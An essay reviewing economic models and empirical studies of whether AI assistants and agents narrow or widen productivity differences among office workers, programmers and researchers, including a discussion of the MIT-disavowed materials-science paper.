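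In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, AI solves 60 and a person can solve 10 of the remaining 40, a success rate of 25%. AI then improves at its weaker kind of knowledge and solves 20 more, including 2 that the person could have solved and 18 that no person could have. The person can now solve 8 of the remaining 20, or 40%. Fewer problems need a person, but each hour of the person's time is worth more because AI has removed many of the problems they would have failed to solve.

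This result depends on people being unable to build on AI's partial progress. If the person could have solved those 18 problems by combining the AI's work with their own, the success rate would have fallen from 70% to 40%. Everyone in this model has the same abilities, so it explains when people remain useful but not which people benefit.

An early version of the 2025 paper did include differences between people. In one extension, AI lacks a kind of knowledge that all people have in full, so every project needs a person, and each person supervises 1/*h* agents. If *h* is 0.2 and AI's other knowledge is 0.9, the most knowledgeable person earns 5 and everyone whose knowledge is 0.9 or less earns 4.5, so almost all of the difference in earnings disappears.

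If the missing ability is research taste, the assumption that everyone has it in full is clearly wrong. Suppose one researcher judges 60% of projects correctly and another only 20%, and the AI knows more than either of them about everything else. The first then produces three times as much as the second, which is the same pattern as in Shockley's model.

### When agents know more than the best solver

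The model predicts that the most knowledgeable person gains from autonomous AI until it matches them. As long as the AI knows less than they do, their pay stays at 1/*h*, or 2 in the pay table, because each improvement in AI shrinks their lead but increases the span by the same proportion. As the AI improves, fewer people know more than it does. Once it can solve everything that the top person can, their pay drops suddenly to 1, which is less than the 1.58 they earned before AI.

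In research, the fall would probably be more gradual, because AI can overtake people at one kind of judgement after another. Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that tactical taste may go first, so a researcher who relies on it could lose their lead well before someone unusually good at choosing problems.

### When access to compute separates researchers

The model also assumes that human time is scarcer than compute. If there is more compute than worthwhile projects can use, autonomous AI takes on all the projects, and people who know less than the AI have no work. Ide and Talamàs find that people who know more than the AI still earn money by solving the problems it can't. Garicano adds that this need not happen if people can create new projects easily enough. Creating a project means turning a messy need into a clear task with a checkable result. In research, that means turning a vague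 worry into a testable question, which is partly a matter of taste.

AI research currently seems closer to the opposite situation. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes AI companies as short of compute for experiments rather than researchers. It quotes a Google Gemini researcher who guessed that ten times as much compute would make the programme about five times faster. If the same is roughly true of individual researchers, having ten times the compute is worth as much as being five times as productive.

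Limited access to agents can easily outweigh a difference in skill. Suppose the two solvers from the first table have agents that each solve nine tenths of their problems. The 95% solver has 50 agents and produces 47.5 units. The 99% solver can afford only 5 agents, which take up a tenth of their time. They spend the rest on their own projects and produce about 5.8 units in total, about an eighth as much.

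Rationing also changes who receives the gains. Ide and Talamàs note in *The Turing Valley* that when compute is scarcer than human time, the gains go to the owners of the machines. A company that gives most of its compute to its strongest researchers increases the effect of their skill. But if compute depends mainly on where someone works, a brilliant researcher at a small non-profit may get less done than an average one at a large AI company, and comparing their output would be a poor way to judge their ability.

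Studies of people who supervise agents may miss this effect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 software developers, 12 of them at the same technology company. Most had generous limits on their use of AI, so cost hardly affected how they supervised their agents.

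## Who gains most when AI is tested on office work, business and coding?

In most experiments with AI assistants, weaker workers have gained more than stronger ones. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts this for AI that only gives advice. But in a few trials where people also had only a chat assistant, the stronger ones gained more, so something other than the AI's autonomy must affect who benefits.

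### Where weaker workers gained more

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as a company introduced an AI assistant that helped them answer customers' questions. On average, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. According to the review *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas and Shukla, 2026), less experienced agents improved by 30–35%, while the top fifth barely sped up and the quality of their work fell slightly.

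Two experiments from 2023 found a similar pattern. Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to some of 444 professionals who were doing short writing tasks, and the weaker writers improved most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who started in the weaker half improved by about 43% and those in the stronger half by about 17%, as Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) report in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

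The consultants' gains reduce the relative gap between the two halves by about 18%. But if one researcher started at 10 units and another at 1, the same percentage gains would still widen the absolute gap, from 9 units to 10.3.

Employers tend to hire people of similar ability for the same job, so workplace studies reveal little about larger differences in ability. In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with varying amounts of education. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a café, with a short report attached, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen group could consult a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report.

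| Average score, in standard deviations | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

AI closed about three quarters of the absolute gap on this scale. Less educated people with AI also scored far higher than more educated people without it. The remaining gap of 0.14 could be due to chance. An AI model marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with those of two economics students who graded a tenth of the answers by hand.

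Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the problem they had just worked on. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't. But they were still 0.20 standard deviations behind the more educated people who had used it, so AI had narrowed the gap in the two groups' work more than the gap in their understanding of it.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, found a similar limit among 573 consultants. They gave some of the consultants ChatGPT and training in how to use it. The tasks were in data science, beyond the consultants' skills, and ChatGPT could not solve them alone. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it but lower than expert data scientists. AI raised the floor for these consultants, who were working outside their field, but only while they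 had it. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the others.

### Where stronger people gained more

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half the owners, chosen at random, could use WhatsApp to ask a GPT-4-based adviser about anything. The other half got a standard business guide, which hardly anyone used.

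The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. Performance rose by about 15% among owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median and fell by about 8% among the rest. If a business in the first group had earned three times as much as one in the second, these changes would raise the ratio to about 3.75.

The evidence that low performers lost is stronger than the evidence that high performers gained. The estimate for high performers is noisy because a few businesses earn far more than the others, and its 95% interval includes zero. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, puts the low performers' loss at nearly 10% and says only that high performers "may have" gained over 15%. The difference between the two groups is statistically clear in both versions.

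Low and high performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different suggestions. Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict from the messages whether an owner was a high or low performer, and it did no better than chance. Both groups received about two dozen suggestions each. Low performers with the adviser were more likely than those without it to cut prices or spend on advertising, which loses money if it doesn't bring in enough customers. High performers chose changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts.

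David Holtz, who worked on the study, told Columbia Business School that people need their own expertise to benefit from AI advice, and that human coaches may help those who lack it.

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) tested 142 undergraduates in a debating competition in Spain. After a first round without AI, a random half had 20 minutes of training with ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for the remaining rounds. Expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored recordings of the debates. *Management Science* published the study in November 2026, but the trial dates from spring 2023 and used GPT-3.5.

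ChatGPT raised the scores of students on merit scholarships by 12%. Other students gained 1.7%, which could be due to chance. The pattern was the same when ability was measured by first-round scores. Students who had scored above the median improved by about 5%, and the rest did not improve. ChatGPT helped weaker students present a clearer position, but it did not help them rebut an opponent or find more convincing evidence, tasks that required them to tell good material from bad.

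How much people gain from AI can depend more on their skill at using it than on their ability at the task. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at a Texas university to spend three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam and the other group scored 48%. Students with higher grades or more prior knowledge did not gain noticeably more from ChatGPT, but students who were skilled at using AI did. Beginners with this skill gained the most.

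Anand and Idan are unclear about how they measured skill at using AI. They list it among the things that students rated themselves on, but later write that they inferred it from students' behaviour. More people also dropped out of the group without ChatGPT (20) than the group with it (9), which may have distorted the comparison.

They also gave some of the beginners a list of topics and an order in which to study them. These students scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for other beginners with ChatGPT, and their scores were less spread out. The list seemed to help the least skilled AI users most, although the evidence for this is weak. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. If the result holds up, a supervisor could narrow the differences between new researchers simply by giving them a plan to follow.

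### Does unequal use explain the split?

Imas and Shukla offer an explanation for the conflicting results. In most controlled studies, researchers choose the task, show people how to use AI and make sure nearly everyone uses it, so AI can make up for what weaker workers lack. Outside these studies, people decide for themselves whether to use AI, how long to spend learning it and what to use it for. People who already have advantages tend to use it more and better, so they gain more.

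There is good evidence that AI use is unequal. Imas and Shukla cite a study of 18,000 Danish workers, in which the people who took up ChatGPT were already earning more before it existed. They also cite a BCG survey in which managers used AI nearly twice as much as front-line staff. But in the Danish study, people were slightly less likely to use ChatGPT with each extra year of experience.

AI use would have to be very unequal to reverse a levelling effect by itself. In the consultant experiment, the weaker half gained about two and a half times as much from AI as the stronger half. Suppose that, outside the experiment, 80% of strong consultants and 40% of weak ones used AI. Average output would rise by about 14% among the strong consultants and about 17% among the weak ones, so AI would still level output slightly. The effect would reverse only if strong consultants were more than two and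 a half times as likely to use AI, or if they also used it better.

The trials only partly support this explanation. In Kenya, the owners were free to choose what to ask about, as Imas and Shukla's argument requires for a widening effect. But low performers used the adviser about as much as high performers. Imas and Shukla write that low performers lost out because they asked about harder problems. Otis and colleagues gave that explanation in a draft from February 2024, but in later versions they replaced it with differences in which advice people acted on.

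The debating competition is harder to reconcile with the argument. Everyone had the same task, and everyone in the ChatGPT group had the same training and preparation time, yet the stronger students gained far more. Imas and Shukla could reply that "adoption" includes how well people use AI, because they define it as everything between having access and getting something of value. But with so broad a definition, almost any widening of the gap between stronger and weaker performers is due to adoption, and the argument no longer helps predict which trials will show it.

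Roldán-Monés suggests instead that weaker people gain most when they can copy the AI's answer, and stronger people gain most when they have to do something with it first. Roldán-Monés says agents in the customer-support study pasted in the AI's answer more than 80% of the time. Debaters, by contrast, have to understand an argument well enough to defend it aloud a few minutes later.

| Trial | Who chose the task? | Could people largely copy the AI's output? | Who gained most? |
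|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Employer | Yes | Less experienced agents |
| Business email in Argentina | Researchers | Yes | Less educated people |
| Debating in Spain | Researchers | No | Stronger students |
| Small businesses in Kenya | Participants | No | Stronger businesses |
| Self-study in Texas | Researchers | No | People skilled at using AI |

The results of these trials match whether people could copy the AI's output more closely than they match who chose the task. But there are only five trials, and they differ in other ways, including the AI model. Copying also helps weaker workers only if the AI's answer is better than their own. Kenyan business owners who followed the AI adviser's generic suggestions did worse than they would have done by ignoring them.

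### Coding with agents

Coding is closer to machine-learning research than customer support or debating is. Studies of programmers disagreed about who gains most, even with early AI assistants. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that an assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and by more for less experienced developers. But Paradis and colleagues found larger effects for experienced developers at Google. Daniotti and colleagues used data on more than 160,000 developers and found that early-career developers gained little.

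Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of who succeeds with a coding agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. This roughly matches the division between research taste and execution.

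A language model read each transcript and rated how much the person seemed to know about that particular task, from novice to expert. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and noticing when the script broke one. A model also judged whether the session had succeeded. "Verified" success also required firm evidence, such as a passing test, saved code or the person's confirmation.

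| Outcome | Novices | Intermediates to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |

These figures adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and whether the person worked in software. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and experts do only slightly better than intermediates. Anthropic concludes that people get most of the benefit from a working grasp of a subject and little more from mastery. Training in coding also mattered surprisingly little. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

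Knowledge helped most when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, while an expert's prompt led to about twelve. Much of this difference comes from what experts work on and which models they use. After adjusting for such factors, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point scale went with 9% more actions, or about 40% more for an expert than for a novice.

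The success figures have a more serious weakness, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. Someone who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and the passing tests also count as evidence of success. Someone who did equally good work without asking for tests could score lower on both. A session that goes smoothly may also make the user look more knowledgeable than they are. Both problems would exaggerate the benefit of expertise, so the true difference between novices and intermediates may be smaller than twofold.

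The study also didn't test the same people without AI. With AI, experts succeeded about twice as often as novices (33% versus 15%), but the gap may have been much larger before. Someone who couldn't write a program had no chance of finishing one. If that person now succeeds nearly as often as a software engineer, AI has greatly narrowed the gap on that task, even though experts still do best.

Randomised trials with skilled programmers would better show how much AI helps the best performers, but they have become difficult to run. In early 2025, the evaluator METR paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers, in which AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first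 trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

These speedup estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. It also had trouble measuring how long a task took when a developer worked on something else while an agent ran.

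The developers missing from the trial matter more than the average result for understanding differences between people. Those who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to avoid a trial that sometimes forbids it. A trial without them will underestimate how much the gains vary, as well as how large they are.

### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Tools that suggest the next few lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding unsupervised agents brought it to 180%.

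| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Increase with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Developers now make more than twice as many commits per release as before. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They also found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not.

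Commits rose by a larger percentage for less active developers, which suggests a levelling effect even with agents. This is some evidence against the prediction that autonomous AI mostly helps the people at the top. It also seems to conflict with Imas and Shukla's view, since these developers chose for themselves whether and how to use AI. But less active developers aren't necessarily less able. A senior engineer who spends most of the week in meetings may make few commits. And since so little of the extra activity reaches a release, developers could become more equal in commits without becoming more equal in finished software.

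Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same kind of bottleneck inside companies. Using records from about 700 firms, they compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased engineers' code output by 20–30%. The number of tasks and projects that firms finished rose by a small amount that could be due to chance, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision.

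Someone therefore has to spend more time checking other people's code. If this falls mainly to the strongest engineers, counting each person's code would make weaker engineers look more productive while hiding the time stronger ones lose to reviewing. Neither study measures who does the extra reviewing, so this is a possibility to check before concluding from code output that AI narrows the gap between engineers.

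### Which results carry over to research

The levelling results are most likely to hold for tasks that someone else has specified. A new researcher writing a standard analysis or turning results into a first draft is in much the same position as the Argentine participants. The task is clear, the material is available and the AI's output may need few changes. People joining an established project should therefore gain a lot if somebody can check the result.

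Choosing what to work on is more like the Kenyan trial. Each owner had about two dozen plausible suggestions and had to pick the few that suited their business. Kanke's agents proposed hundreds of experiments, but only a minority were strong. A researcher who can identify the strong ones gains much more from the list than one who picks at random. This advantage may not last. The Kenyan adviser used a model from 2023, and the best models now compete with experts at choosing experiments on a given problem. An adviser that could rank its own suggestions well would have prevented much of the low performers' loss.

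Anthropic's finding that being competent is enough to get most of the benefit probably holds for getting an agent to do what its user wants. It is much less informative about whether what the user wanted was valuable. A session that correctly tests a hypothesis counts as a success whether the hypothesis is dull or important. Strong researchers differ from competent ones largely in which problems they choose, so this measure would miss much of their advantage.

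Most of the levelling studies have a similar limitation. A score out of ten can show that one email is better than another, but not that one piece of work is worth a hundred times as much. Research output is heavy-tailed, so much of the total depends on differences that such a scale cannot record. Of the trials that compared strong and weak performers, the Kenyan one came closest to an open-ended measure by using profit and revenue, and it found that AI widened the gap between them. Its uncertain estimate for high performers also shows how hard it is to measure gains in that group, because a few people can change the average.

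Whether people use AI at all probably matters less in machine-learning research than in the wider economy. METR struggled to find programmers who would work without it, and researchers who write code every day would probably be reluctant too. They may still differ widely in how well they use it and how many agents they can afford to run. Unequal adoption explains differences between fields, or between well-funded institutions and others, better than it explains differences within one AI laboratory.

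Research probably also has a bottleneck like the one in software, which affects how soon AI might start to increase differences between researchers. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in software, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The earlier calculation from Jones's model, in which AI does six of eight research tasks, assumed a weaker bottleneck, with an elasticity of 0.5. On that assumption, differences between researchers exceed their original size once AI is nine times as cost-effective as people at its six tasks. With an elasticity of 0.25, this happens at about four times. That figure is only a rough guide because the two models divide up the work differently. But if bottlenecks are as tight in research as in software, the levelling phase could be short.

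## What has happened to researchers' own output?

Experiments on office workers and programmers give only indirect evidence of how AI affects research. *Equalizing or Polarizing?* (2026), by Tianyu Jiang, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, and Yuqing Wang, provides a more direct test by comparing academic economists. It combines a survey of 227 economists, signs of AI-assisted writing in papers, and publication records from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economists' drafts as working papers.

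According to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026), Jiang and Wang found that where exposure to AI was greater, the output of economists who had no research assistant was closer to that of colleagues who had one, but juniors were further behind seniors.

AI can now do much of a research assistant's work, such as cleaning data, writing code and searching the literature, so one would expect it to help economists who have no assistant. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, these economists placed a higher proportion of their papers in leading journals, and the gap between them and economists with assistants narrowed. There were also signs that researchers in small teams wrote more working papers and published faster. The loss of assistants among other economists explains little of the narrower gap, because Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing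 Human Research Assistants?*, found that the share of NBER papers thanking an assistant fell only from 40% to 37%.

The second result is more surprising, because junior economists used AI more than senior ones and were more likely to use agents. Imas and Shukla's argument that AI widens gaps through unequal use can't explain this result, since the group that used AI more fell further behind. Jiang and Wang conclude that senior economists got more out of the AI they used. For example, if juniors use AI on 80% of their projects and gain 10% on each, their output rises by 8%, while seniors who use it on 40% and gain 30% on each raise theirs by 12%.

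Junior economists also tend to have fewer assistants, so AI should have helped them more. If seniors still pulled ahead, something else must have outweighed that advantage. It may have been expertise, as Jiang and Wang think. Or senior economists may have had more half-finished projects and unused data, which AI helped them work through. In that case, their lead might shrink once they run out of old projects.

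Jiang and Wang found only weak evidence that AI raised the average output of working papers. If the average barely changed while some groups produced more, others probably produced the same number or fewer. AI would then have increased some differences between economists without clearly raising the floor.

### Why gaps might narrow and then widen

Jiang and Wang explain the two results with a model in which AI helps people with little support by taking over execution, but also makes accumulated expertise more valuable. Gaps can therefore narrow at first, but they can widen later if AI gets better at conceptual work.

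AI with better ideas could help even the people who already have good ideas. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a researcher's output is their capacity for execution multiplied by the value of their ideas. A junior without an assistant has 1 unit of execution and ideas worth 2. A senior with an assistant has 2 units of execution and ideas worth 3.

| What AI does | Junior's output | Senior's output | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
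|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Adds 4 units of execution for each person | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 × 3 = 18 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Also improves ideas, twofold for the junior and 2.5-fold for the senior | 5 × 4 = 20 | 6 × 7.5 = 45 | 25 | 2.25 |
| Instead supplies both people with ideas worth 8 | 5 × 8 = 40 | 6 × 8 = 48 | 8 | 1.2 |

In the third row, AI suggests ways to develop an idea, and the senior is better at telling which suggestions are worth pursuing. In the fourth, AI's own ideas are better than either person's, so it no longer matters which person had the better ideas. Whether the gap widens again depends on whether conceptual AI needs an expert to use it well, as Jiang and Wang assume in their prediction.

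The example also shows why a narrowing gap at one time is weak evidence about the long run. Someone who ran a study at the second stage would find a strong levelling effect but couldn't tell which of the last two rows would come next.

### Social scientists who write with AI

Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, found much larger average gains, with early-career researchers benefiting most. They followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and the other social sciences from 2019 to 2025, using journal article records from the Scopus database.

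The database doesn't record who used AI, so they inferred it from vocabulary. They started with 65 words that earlier studies had linked to AI-written text, such as "delve" and "tapestry", and kept the twelve that appeared at least three times as often in 2025 as in 2021. They counted an author as an AI-assisted writer if these twelve words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022.

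They then paired each of 53,709 AI-assisted writers with a researcher whose vocabulary had not changed in this way. Before ChatGPT, the two had published about the same amount each year and in similar journals. They were alike in field, career length, gender and how close their country's language is to English. Any difference between them that appeared after 2022 is the estimated effect of AI-assisted writing.

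| Year | Extra articles by AI-assisted writers, compared with their pairs |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 19% |
| 2024 | 42% |
| 2025 | 72% |

Other definitions of an AI-assisted writer give figures for 2025 from about 52% to 88%. The average prestige of the journals they published in also rose by about 1%. Authors' best placement of the year improved by 5%, and their worst fell by 3%. Publishing more articles tends by itself to raise the best placement and lower the worst. When Filimonovic and colleagues held the number of articles constant, only the improvement in the best placement remained.

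Gains were similar for men and women and across the three fields. They were largest for early-career researchers and for authors in countries whose languages are furthest from English. Filimonovic and colleagues had expected this, because these groups find it hardest to write a publishable article in English. They argue in ProMarket's *GenAI Is Already Boosting Scientific Output. We Should Embrace It* (2026) that AI is reducing a long-held advantage of native English speakers and elite institutions. If they are right, AI has both raised the floor and narrowed the differences between researchers.

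However, inferring AI use from published text can create gains that aren't real. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed how this happens in a study of preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues. That study dated each researcher's adoption of AI from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. A researcher is more likely to have an abstract flagged in a month when they post five than in a month when they post one. The recorded adoption date therefore tends to be in a busy month, even if AI has no effect on output.

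Filimonovic and colleagues avoid this version of the problem because they don't estimate when each author adopted AI. But an author who publishes more still has more chances to use one of the twelve words and so be classed as AI-assisted. Suppose AI has no effect, nobody used the words before 2023, and one paper in ten has contained one since, whoever wrote it. Half of the authors publish two papers in 2023–2025 and the other half publish six. An author with two papers has a 19% chance of being classed as AI-assisted, and an author with six has a 47% chance. The "AI-assisted" group would then publish about 35% more per author than the others, although the two groups had identical records before 2023.

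This artefact could also create a false levelling effect. The size of the false gain depends on how much output varies, so if the authors in the example publish either three papers or five, it is only about 8%. Output probably varies more among early-career researchers than established ones, because some get research jobs and others get heavy teaching loads. Early-career researchers could therefore appear to gain more from AI when they don't.

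It is hard to say how much of the 72% arises in this way. When Filimonovic and colleagues required a larger change in vocabulary, which reduces the number of chance classifications, the estimate stayed above 50%. Some of the comparison authors probably used AI without leaving traces in their abstracts, which would make the estimate too low. But Jiang and Wang found a weak average effect among economists, which suggests that 72% is too high, at least for that group.

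### Why the two studies disagree about juniors

Jiang and Wang's result for research assistants fits the result for authors outside English-speaking countries. An economist without an assistant and a sociologist who struggles to write in English both lack help with execution that others can afford, and AI provides it cheaply. The studies' results conflict only on career stage.

The conflict may come from the choice of people rather than the choice of field, since Filimonovic and colleagues found similar gains in economics and the other fields. A junior economist who writes NBER working papers usually has excellent training and well-connected co-authors, and probably writes good English, so writing was never the main obstacle. A junior lecturer elsewhere may have sound results that have gone unpublished for a year because turning them into an English article takes so long.

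The outcomes also differ. Scopus covers thousands of journals, so Filimonovic and colleagues count many articles that needed only to be competent. NBER economists mostly aim for a few highly selective journals, where a paper needs a good question and a convincing way to answer it. AI that improves writing and coding would help juniors more with the first kind of paper than with the second, where senior economists' experience counts for more.

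Both studies could be right about the same people if they measured the gap differently. Filimonovic and colleagues estimate percentage gains. A larger percentage gain for juniors shrinks the relative gap but can still widen the absolute gap.

Filimonovic and colleagues also include only people who published both before and after ChatGPT's release, so their early-career researchers had already shown that they could publish without AI. The study does not cover people who entered research later or those who gave up, the groups for whom a higher floor would matter most.

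### AI feedback on 31,020 manuscripts

In both of these studies, researchers decided for themselves whether to use AI. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead sent AI feedback to researchers who had not asked for it. They collected new manuscripts posted on the preprint site arXiv in the first half of 2024 and randomly chose half of them. They emailed the researchers who wrote these manuscripts a link to AI-written comments on their paper, along with alternative titles and a grammar check. The other researchers received nothing.

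The analysis covers the 31,020 manuscripts that nobody had revised before the feedback went out. The feedback raised the number of revised versions in the following month by 12.55%. Authors rarely revise a manuscript in any given month, so this increase amounts to 5 extra revisions per 1,000 manuscripts, on top of about 40 that would have happened anyway. Across the whole experiment, that is roughly 80 extra revisions.

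| Manuscripts | Increase in revisions |
|---|---|
| All | 12.55% |
| No contacted author in an English-speaking country | 19.9% |
| Shorter reference lists | 26.4% |
| Authors early in their careers | 18.9% |
| Authors with a low h-index | 20.2% |

(An author's h-index is the largest number *h* for which they have *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.)

The effect was small and could have been zero for manuscripts in the other group in each comparison, such as those by senior or highly cited authors. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback helps most where researchers find it hard to get comments from colleagues. Everyone in the treatment group got the same kind of feedback, so differences in willingness to try AI or skill at prompting it can't explain the pattern.

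But a clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another don't prove that the two groups differ. Suppose the effect for early-career authors just reaches the usual 5% threshold of significance, and the estimate for senior authors is zero and equally precise. A difference that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. If the estimate for senior authors is above zero, the evidence of a difference is weaker still. The four divisions also overlap, since most early-career authors have a low h-index, so they aren't independent confirmations.

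Wang and colleagues did not establish that the revised papers were better. They compared the old and new versions and found hints of more changes of substance, but little difference in surface edits such as spelling and formatting. The email may also have worked partly as a reminder, since the control group got no message. Established authors may have ignored the feedback because they were busy, because colleagues had already told them the same things, or because the comments weren't good enough to act on.

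Under the last explanation, the levelling pattern in the table arose because the 2024 models gave feedback that was useful to students but obvious to professors. Today's models may give feedback that is also useful to professors, which could shrink or reverse the difference between the two groups.

The experiment also slightly increased later AI use among authors whose earlier papers showed little sign of it. A detector estimated that AI wrote 15.0% of the text in the abstracts of those who had received feedback, compared with 14.2% for the others. This increase, too, was clear only among less established authors. If that holds more widely, showing people what AI can do may help to even out its use.

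### Who gains from citing AI research

Scientists can also benefit from AI methods without using a chatbot. A biologist, for example, may use machine learning to classify images of cells. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, studied who benefits from this kind of knowledge. They checked whether papers outside computer science cited any AI research, then compared how often those that did and those that didn't were cited over the next five years.

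Papers that cited AI research generally received more citations, though the advantage varied a lot between fields. Senior scientists gained more than juniors from citing any AI research at all, while juniors gained more from citing a lot of it. Juniors also tended to cite newer and more influential AI papers.

Tan and colleagues had predicted this difference from scientists' reputations. When a well-known scientist cites some AI work, readers may take it as a sign that the scientist is keeping up with the field. A junior scientist has no reputation to lend weight to a passing reference, so they have to show command of the methods. If this is correct, part of the senior scientists' gain comes from how readers see them rather than from better research. The results fit the prediction but don't rule out other explanations, such as senior scientists having better collaborators for AI projects.

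Institutions in the middle of the range of AI capability had the largest percentage gains. Papers from the leading AI institutions attracted more readers who work on AI. Tan and colleagues argue that the middle institutions know enough to use AI well but stay closer to the problems of other fields. For example, a chemist at one of them may write a paper that other chemists can use. Even these middle institutions are fairly strong, since the study included only institutions that had appeared in a ranking of AI research for at least eight years between 2015 and 2025.

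We can learn little from these results about AI assistants or agents. No paper published since ChatGPT's release has had five years to collect citations, so they mainly describe an earlier period, when using AI required specialist knowledge. They are more useful as a warning about simple predictions, because being closest to the technology did not bring the largest percentage gain, and whether senior or junior researchers did better depended on how deeply they engaged with it.

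### The materials-science study that MIT disavowed

For about six months, the strongest evidence that AI widens differences between scientists was a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* appeared in November 2024. It described an experiment at the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials, introducing it to teams in a random order so that scientists who already had it could be compared with those who didn't.

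The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and that patent filings rose by 39%. It also reported that the output of the top scientists nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained almost nothing.

It also offered an explanation that closely matched the widening view. The tool reportedly automated 57% of the work of generating ideas, so scientists spent more of their time judging the materials it suggested. The best scientists used their knowledge of the field to pick out promising candidates, while the others wasted time and money testing bad ones. In this report's terms, AI had taken over part of the execution and some of the idea generation, and who benefited depended on their research taste.

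Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper in the *Wall Street Journal*, and many discussions of AI in science cited it. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts with Acemoglu and Autor about how the tool worked and about the experiment. The two economists took these concerns to MIT, which carried out a confidential review.

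On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which was considering the paper, to mark it as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor publicly disowned the findings. MIT said the author was no longer at the university but did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy. None of the paper's figures, including the average gain of 44%, can be used as evidence.

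Without this paper, no large experiment on working scientists supports the view that AI widens the differences between researchers. The paper had seemed to combine randomly assigned access to AI, a measure of each scientist's ability beforehand, and results tested in a laboratory. None of the other studies of researchers' output has all three. Jiang and Wang's comparison of senior and junior researchers is now the closest substitute, but it isn't an experiment, and seniority is only a rough measure of ability.

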